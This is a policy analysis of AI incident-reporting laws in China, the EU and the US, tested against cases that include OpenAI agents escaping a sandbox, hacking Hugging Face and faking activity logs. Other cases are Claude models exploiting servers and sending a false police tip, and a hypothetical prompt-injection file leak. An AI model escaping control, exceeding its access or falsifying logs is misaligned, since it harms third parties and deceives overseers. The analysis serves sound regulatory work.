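The same AI failure can require a report within hours in one country and no report in another, depending mainly on what triggers the duty to report. Most of the rules apply only once an AI system has caused serious harm, but China's vulnerability rules apply as soon as a company learns of a flaw.

| Rules | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
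|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, cybersecurity incidents | Harm above a threshold, such as a loss of 5 million yuan | Operator of the damaged network | Usually the provincial CAC office | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Company normally tells people whose data leaked | 10 million yuan |
| China, product vulnerabilities | A flaw, even an unused one | Maker | MIIT | 2 days | Maker warns users who need to act | 500,000 yuan (2021 figure) |
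| **China, planned duty** | "Incidents" and "vulnerabilities", both undefined | Developers and operators | Unknown authority | Unknown | Companies would disclose risks; unknown for reports | Unknown |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Serious harm from a high-risk system | Usually the provider | National authority or AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | No duty to publish reports | Unclear for a single missed report |
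| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Developer | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No duty to publish reports | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are using, or a severe security incident | Manufacturer | ENISA and a national response team | 24 hours | Manufacturer tells affected users | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
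| California, SB 53 | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception of the developer | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Reports confidential; yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Frontier developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty on developers to publish reports | $3 million for a repeat violation |

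Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident exactly as California and New York do. The results for those two states should therefore also hold in Illinois. To compare the rules, we assume in each case below that every law is in force and covers the companies involved.

### OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems

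In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they got around the restriction and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The warning of 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

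| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; around this time, an internal team notices such access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and starts repairs, then resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face login details and enter its systems |
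| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the models the company hosts for the public. The agents also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four services.

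This is probably the international emergency that Wang said a Chinese model helped respond to, though Wang named neither the event nor the model. Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried commercial models, but the requests were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so Z.ai did not have to take part.

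The next table shows who would have had to report. The dates for OpenAI count from 20 July, when it learned that its models were involved. JFrog makes Artifactory, a software-distribution tool whose flaws the models used to get out of the test environment.

| Rules | Who would report | Latest date | Report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, incidents | Hugging Face and OpenAI, each for its own network | 4 hours after discovery | Only if the damage crossed a threshold |
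| China, vulnerabilities | JFrog | 10 July | Yes |
| EU, Article 55 | OpenAI | 25 July, under the code | Probably |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act | JFrog | 24 hours after learning of the attack | Unclear |
| New York | OpenAI | 23 July | Same test as California |
| California | OpenAI | 4 August | No, according to the state |

Article 73 would not apply because a hacking test is not one of the listed high-risk uses. Wang seems to have had the event in mind, so his planned duty would probably cover it, but he gave no deadline.

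China's incident measures focus on the damaged network, so Hugging Face would have to grade the event by its own losses. The known leak was small. The threshold for direct loss is 5 million yuan, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, but the cost of the investigation and repairs might exceed the threshold if the CAC counted it as a direct loss. Hugging Face would also have 24 hours to tell the police about a break-in, and it did report the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI would have to report serious damage to its own network, but the measures would not require it to explain what its models had done to another company's network.

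The earliest report certain to be required would come under the vulnerability rules. OpenAI had told JFrog about one of the flaws by 8 July, so JFrog would have had to inform MIIT by 10 July, ten days before OpenAI connected its models to Hugging Face. But JFrog would have to report only the weakness in its software, not that AI agents had escaped from a test.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty applies when a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw, and it is unclear whether an AI agent would count as one here. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test behaves like an attacker, but OpenAI meant no harm and had not told the agent to do it. A cautious manufacturer would report within 24 hours, because its customers face the same danger whether or not the agent counts as malicious.

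### The dispute over OpenAI's duty to report

It is uncertain whether the event was a serious incident under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the known damage was small. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face event was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

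Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers contest whether the Act covers such events at all. One possible ground is that the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. That exclusion would fit the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never intended to release it. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI distinguished that model from the unreleased one, and Sol agents also copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

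OpenAI's reporting of other events to the EU leaves the question open. It filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about the incident. If the law required a report on the abandoned wiki, it would surely require one for breaking into a working company's servers, but OpenAI may have filed the wiki report only out of caution.

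The AI Office has sought information beyond incident reports. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging that the documents they had volunteered about their models' intrusions were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

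In California, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the event had not met the threshold. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require injury, death or a catastrophe, so only the fourth, deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena divide the deception category into three tests.

This test requires that the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had hidden their actions. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the test much easier to meet.

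The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. On their reading, it doesn't cover OpenAI's test, which OpenAI designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior".

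The last test, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI has called the event a "warning shot" and expects many other models to reach similar abilities soon. A regulator could use those statements as evidence of higher risk, so the case for a report was stronger at the end of August than when Snow spoke. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

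Even if all these duties had applied to OpenAI, its reports would have come after the intrusion. The better opportunity to report was in late May, when agents had already reached the internet and an internal team had noticed. If OpenAI had been required to report even escapes that harm nobody, within California's 15-day deadline, an authority would have known by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. That assumes OpenAI's staff would have recognised the event as an escape. The company says the leaders of its response on 5 July did not know about the improvised message board the agents were using to cooperate.

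### Anthropic's models on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about the murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

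The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's own report gives 8 October as the date it told the police. The site had marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it, and the police found no sign of a breach. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

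Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an event would have affected only those nine days. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 1 October, and a 15-day deadline on 13 October. To shorten the 72-day delay, a law would have to require companies to monitor what their models do during tests.

None of the incident rules clearly required a report about the tip. In California and New York, the deception category covers a model that deceives its developer, and this one misled the police. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. A tip that went straight to a spam folder is hard to call a serious incident under Article 55. If detectives had arrested an innocent person because of it, the EU might have required a report within 15 days for a breach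 of fundamental-rights obligations. California would still not have required one unless someone had been physically injured and the model had escaped control or met one of the other conditions.

In China, the tip to the police website would not have counted as a reportable cybersecurity incident, because it damaged neither the network nor its data. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, the provider would have had to report the false statement if it came from a chatbot offered to the public and counted as unlawful content. But those measures exclude internal tests like Anthropic's. Wang's planned duty could cover such a test if "incident" is defined to include false statements to public bodies and the duty extends to tests that reach real people.

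Some of the other actions resemble the Hugging Face event more closely. One model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a flaw to run commands on a university's server. Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens on a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the map's server. In another case, it got data from a state agency without paying the required fee.

Under the EU's code, Anthropic would have five days to report any of these cases that amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and knew of no case that involved customer data, so it could reasonably conclude that none was a serious breach. It is also unclear whether Article 55 covers harm that occurs entirely outside the EU. California would not require a report, because the models injured nobody and the published descriptions do not mention the models deceiving Anthropic itself.

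Under China's rules, reporting would depend on the owners of the websites. The university might have to tell the police about a break-in, and the maker of the faulty software would have two days to report the flaw to MIIT. But those deadlines start only when the owner or maker learns of the problem, so a problem they don't notice would go unreported. Hugging Face noticed its intruders without help, whereas the Philadelphia police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

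Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each of the government agencies involved. No AI-specific rule required this, and the company could choose when to do it and how much to publish.

### A flaw in a Chinese open-weight model

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, a researcher in Shanghai tells a Chinese developer about a flaw in its open-weight model, which has millions of downloads. An instruction hidden in a document can make an assistant built on the model send its owner's files to a stranger. As far as anyone knows, no attacker has exploited the flaw.

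China is the only one of these places that would probably require a report. If the flaw counts as a product vulnerability, the developer has until Wednesday 13 January to report it to MIIT. The case for counting it is strong because an attacker could use it to steal data, as with an ordinary software bug. If the flaw also endangered national security or the public interest, the Network Data Security Management Regulations would require a report within 24 hours, by Tuesday morning. Millions of downloads would support a finding of such danger, but the developer would have to judge how many people use the model in a way that exposes their files. The four-hour rule for incidents would not apply because nobody has been harmed.

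Reporting the flaw would not fix copies of the model already in use. The developer could release a new version and post a warning on the model's download page, but it could not contact everyone who had built on the old one. The 2021 provisions would also bar the researcher from warning a German company whose assistant was based on the model, unless that company counted as the provider of the affected product. MIIT and the police ministry could therefore know about the danger while the German company did not.

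A researcher in California could warn the German company directly, because China's limits on publication apply to people in China. But telling the Chinese developer would still start the two-day deadline, so China's government could be the first to learn of a flaw found in California.

In the EU, reporting the unexploited flaw would be voluntary under the Cyber Resilience Act, and Article 55 would require no report without a serious incident. If attackers started using the trick and the German company learned of this at noon on 1 February, it would have until noon on 2 February to send an early warning about its assistant. The Chinese developer's position is less clear. The exemption for non-commercial software might not cover it, because a company that gives its model away can still earn money from related services. It is also unclear whether a file of weights counts as a software product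 by itself.

Neither California nor New York would require a report until the flaw contributed to a critical safety incident. Theft of files would not by itself require a report unless it caused a catastrophe.

If the 2021 provisions already cover the flaw, Wang's planned duty would add little to the report MIIT receives. It could change what the public learns, because the developer might also have to warn that assistants built on the model can leak files. The duty would matter more for a weakness that involves no attacker, such as a model that sometimes recommends dangerous doses.

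### Which trigger would catch which case?

No single trigger would cover all three cases. The table includes unauthorised access by an AI system, regardless of harm, which none of the laws uses as a trigger by itself.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Claude on real websites | Open-weight flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Doubtful | No | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows higher catastrophic risk | Doubtful | No, on the published facts | No |
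| Unauthorised access, with or without harm | Yes, from late May | Yes for the servers, no for the police tip | No |
| A flaw, even an unused one | Yes, but only the flaw | Yes for faulty software, no for the police tip | Yes |

Harm thresholds perform worst because they exclude events that ended well by luck. The spam filter stopped the false tip, but the model would have behaved the same way if a detective had read it. Vulnerability duties catch more because they apply before anyone knows how much damage a flaw will do. However, the reports they require describe flaws in a product. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a vulnerability report could have helped other Artifactory users protect themselves, but it could not have explained why OpenAI's models kept attacking.

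Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, and of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. They also criticise the deception category for requiring a developer to know too much before reporting. Reports are meant to start investigations, and an investigation may be needed to establish whether a model deceived anyone or whether catastrophic risk has risen.

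The objection to a wider trigger is that it would bring in many trivial events. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services similarly told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover all security incidents at AI companies. Models try forbidden things during tests often enough for this objection to matter. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by requiring only a short notice at first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the event, and by letting companies report less urgent matters periodically.

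China could combine the two wider triggers more easily than the American states could, because Wang has already named both incidents and vulnerabilities, and MIIT already receives reports of flaws that have not been exploited. The combination would still not cover the false tip, because the model entered no system without permission and exploited no flaw. To cover it, a rule would have to include harmful actions that a model takes through a form open to anyone.

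## Who learns from the reports, and do such duties work?

Wang spoke of reports to the authorities and of disclosure, probably to the public. His sentence on companies did not mention other developers or foreign governments, although both may depend on the same models or face the same attacks. China's existing duties also favour the authorities:

| Audience | What it receives in China today | What Wang's plan could add |
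|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Reports of serious leaks and outages, unlawful output and unpatched product flaws | Incidents that damage no network, such as a chatbot injuring a patient |
| Users and the public | Notices about leaks, and about flaws that require users to act | Warnings about a model's known dangers |
| Other developers | Warnings about flaws in components they use | Nothing that Wang specified |
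| Foreign governments | Nothing that companies must send them | Vulnerability notices and risk warnings, if governments agree to exchange them |

### What Chinese developers publish now

Chinese companies already publish some safety information voluntarily. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by the government-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about how they manage safety. The commitments have no legal force and set no threshold or deadline for reporting incidents.

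Outside reviewers can get a developer to publish more about a model's safety. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a technical paper that contained little about safety. After reviewers for the journal *Nature* asked for more, DeepSeek added safety tests, and the journal published the revised paper that September. DeepSeek rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, roughly level with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It also warned that an open model's safeguards are easier to get round.

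Moonshot volunteered a more specific figure in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that removing cyberattack material from the model's training cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so readers could see that the new one was still much better at hacking.

In August, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, got out of a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chinese standards allow for outside testing like this. Developers may commission safety assessments from third parties, and the standards envisage independent bodies and security researchers testing open models.

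The consultancy Concordia AI runs the most systematic of these checks. Its monitoring platform scores Chinese and foreign models on an index that combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards hold. An early report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, gives the rise in the highest score that any model had reached over the previous year:

| Area of risk | Rise in the record score |
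|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

These figures describe the riskiest model in each area, so the average model did not necessarily become 50 per cent more dangerous. The GPT and Claude models kept low scores throughout, while the scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and later fell for cyberattacks.

Concordia AI's later findings were more worrying. In May, its *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests may explain some of the increase.

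Such monitoring can reveal a weakness that a developer would rather not advertise, but not what happened inside the company, such as an agent escaping during training, or what happened to a particular customer. At least 12 AI companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These frameworks describe the tests and precautions that a company intends to use, so people outside the company still need incident reports to learn what went wrong.

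### Evidence from incident databases and older industries

No AI-specific reporting duty has existed long enough for anyone to measure its effect on safety. The best-known record of AI failures, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on press coverage. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. The rise could mean that AI was doing more harm, that more people were using it or that journalists were paying more attention. Failures that never reach the press are missing. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably be missing too if Anthropic had not reported it.

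Hospital reporting systems can miss most cases of harm. In a study published in 2012, the inspector general of the US health department took cases of harm that doctors had identified from patients' records and checked whether the hospitals' own systems contained reports of them. They did for only about 14 per cent of the cases. Staff had not thought they were supposed to report most of the missing cases. The same could happen under a Chinese duty that leaves "incident" undefined, even if every company means to comply.

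Aviation has the strongest record, and the American reporting system grew out of a failure to share a warning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and nearly hit the ground. United had warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines.

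The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details, warns the industry about hazards and publishes the reports in a searchable database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

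A 2001 Danish law tested the effect of fear more directly. It required air traffic controllers to report incidents, but promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most mistakes. Reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from about 15 in the year before the reform to about 980 in the first year after it, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg's account. The duty, the confidentiality and the immunity all began together, so these figures can't show which mattered most. They also don't measure how many accidents were prevented. But such a large increase strongly suggests that controllers had previously left many incidents unreported.

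Data breach laws offer some evidence on whether disclosure duties work. In a 2011 study covering 2002 to 2009, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared identity theft in American states before and after the states began requiring companies to notify people whose data had leaked. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 per cent on average. The benefit is modest, and much identity theft has other causes, but the result suggests that notification can reduce harm. People may have protected their accounts, or companies may have guarded data better to avoid sending the letters.

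A reporting duty also depends on companies reporting honestly. Since 2021 American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. The dragging became known because there was video and other people had seen the victim. When an AI model misbehaves in a developer's private test, there may be no outside witness.

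Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University therefore proposed in 2024 that governments combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from citizens. A hospital patient could then report a dangerous dose that the chatbot's developer didn't know about. Wang's plan covers only reports from companies, though Chinese users can already describe such a case on the CAC's complaints platform.

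### Confidential or public reports

The Danish figures support keeping reports confidential, because people avoid making reports that they expect to harm them. Companies behave in a similar way. A 2018 study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne looked at cyberattacks on American listed companies. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent when the company had disclosed the attack and 3.6 per cent when outsiders later uncovered it. The researchers concluded that managers were withholding information about the more serious attacks.

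That finding can also support a public, enforceable duty, because the cases companies had voluntarily disclosed to investors were the milder ones. Outsiders can compare a public report with what customers experienced and notice an omission. If only the regulator sees a report, nobody else can tell whether the company told the truth or whether the regulator acted on it. This matters especially in China, where the press and the courts have less freedom to question an agency.

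NASA's compromise is to publish the lessons from reports while protecting the people who made them. This would be harder to do for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, so a report without names could have come from any of them, but readers could often guess which company had built "a large open-weight model with strong coding skills". To make guessing harder, an authority could wait several months before publishing, group similar events and leave out details that identify a model. California plans to publish similar reports from 2027. But when only one or two developers could have had an event, the authority would still have to choose between encouraging candid reports and publishing what it learns.

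Some people object to leniency because a company that escapes punishment for every failure it reports has less reason to prevent the next one. Aviation limits this problem by excluding crimes and accidents from the protection. Leniency calls for more caution with AI because the duty falls on companies, which may profit from releasing a model early and keeping quiet about its faults. The American and Danish aviation systems mainly protect individual pilots and controllers, who gain little from a dangerous mistake. Firmly protecting engineers who speak up, while giving their companies limited leniency, would be closer to what worked in aviation. American pilots also know the conditions for protection in advance, whereas leniency under China's cybersecurity measures is discretionary.

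Publicising a flaw can help attackers more than companies' critics sometimes admit. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş analysed security data from 11 million computers and found that the number of attacks using a flaw could rise as much as 100,000-fold after it became public. But attackers had already been using the flaws for an average of ten months before that, so secrecy had not kept everyone safe. Publicity also puts pressure on software makers to fix flaws. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public.

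Researchers can keep some of that pressure while limiting attacks by giving the maker time to prepare a fix before publishing. One group did this in 2023, after finding that ChatGPT would reveal pieces of its training data, including personal information, when asked to repeat a single word forever. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published at the end of November. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way because many have no complete fix.

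If only the finder and one developer know about such a flaw, other developers may leave it unfixed in their own models, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. Shayne Longpre and colleagues make this point in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) and propose three changes. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not only security bugs, and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose model might be affected. Those developers could then fix the flaw without the public seeing instructions for exploiting it.

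China could build such a centre more easily than most countries, since MIIT's platform and the new AI vulnerability database already collect reports of flaws. Researchers would also need legal protection, because China's 2021 rules restrict what they may publish but don't protect them from lawsuits. The centre would help foreign developers only if it were allowed to tell them about the flaws.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

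Wang wanted countries to coordinate their vulnerability notices and risk warnings within a "multilateral framework". According to East Money, he also called on them to bring their regulatory systems closer together, develop safety standards jointly and build mutual trust in AI systems. The most concrete step so far involves only two countries:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Trump visits China, and the two governments agree to set up a dialogue on AI |
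| September | Officials hold the first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York |
| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington; the two sides agree on a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November |
| 10 November | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the American agenda |
| 19 November | Xi and Trump meet in Shenzhen |

The May agreement was set to end a two-year break in direct talks on AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the New York session, held under the framework for trade negotiations, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (Wallstreetcn, 2026). This arrangement gives AI safety senior attention but also ties it to disputes over tariffs and chips.

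The two governments described the September agreement in nearly identical terms. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a communication channel for "AI-related incidents". The White House, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), wrote of "SI incidents" because the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence". The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council said "in" November. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

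Bessent expected the dialogue to cover more than an emergency line. Before the Shenzhen meeting, he said it would include methods of testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

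The leaders' meeting produced little public detail about incidents. In the Chinese account, published in Yicai's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump named superintelligence as an area for cooperation. The account does not mention the channel. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent presented a different result the next day: an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how that would work. By early December, neither government was known to have announced that the separate round of AI talks had taken place or that the channel was operating. The two presidents are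 due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Just before Shenzhen, neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

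Suppose an AI agent run by a Chinese company breaks into an American electricity supplier's network while following a badly worded instruction. A quick message from Beijing could persuade Washington that the Chinese state had not ordered the intrusion, but Beijing can send that message only if it knows what happened. The CAC's measures don't require the company to report what its agent did to someone else's network, so Beijing might first hear about the intrusion from Washington. The United States has the same weakness, because its state laws may not require a report, and any they do require go to state offices. A domestic duty like the one Wang described would therefore make the channel more useful.

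Even a channel between China and the United States that worked well would exclude other countries, including Australia. EconoTimes also reported that one of OpenAI's models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. Wang's multilateral framework could include Australia, but it is still only a proposal.

### Could the two countries exchange vulnerabilities?

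Wang's call for vulnerability notices partly conflicts with China's own rules, which bar organisations and individuals from sending unpublished flaws abroad except to the product's maker. The Chinese government could still pass a flaw to another government, but it would choose what to share and when. The other government could not easily tell what Beijing had kept back.

American companies would also hesitate to report flaws to China, because there is evidence that Chinese intelligence can see many of the flaws that reach official databases. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Such a platform could help protect Chinese hospitals and power stations, but if Chen's ministry had access to it, foreign companies would have to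 assume that their reports might be used for espionage as well as defence.

China and the United States distrust each other. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now use AI to find flaws and mount sophisticated attacks on China's critical infrastructure, and The Straits Times reported that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Bessent told CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that America's best defence was to keep its lead. Each government therefore has a reason to learn about flaws in the other country's systems and to keep flaws in its own secret.

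In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He would keep the dialogue narrow and tighten export controls to change China's incentives. This pressure might give Washington more leverage, but it could also make Chinese officials less willing to admit that a Chinese model had caused an accident, and a channel for reporting incidents depends on such admissions.

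Others would begin with less sensitive information. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that technical experts from government agencies meet regularly to exchange research and ideas on assessing and reducing the risks of models. The meetings would not require the two governments to trade concessions. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency. Officials who already know each other are more likely to believe a message that an intrusion was an accident.

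Such an alert would need little technical detail. It could give the time, the systems affected, whether the agent was still active and whom to call, without revealing how the agent got in. Sharing information about unpatched flaws is much harder, because the information that lets one country defend itself also lets it attack the other. The two governments could more easily agree to notify the product's maker directly and warn each other once a fix is available, which would need no exception to China's 2021 rules.

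Even a prompt incident warning comes after something has gone wrong. In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Incident reports could inform those talks by showing which precautions had failed, but only if each government were willing to share some of its own companies' failures with the other.
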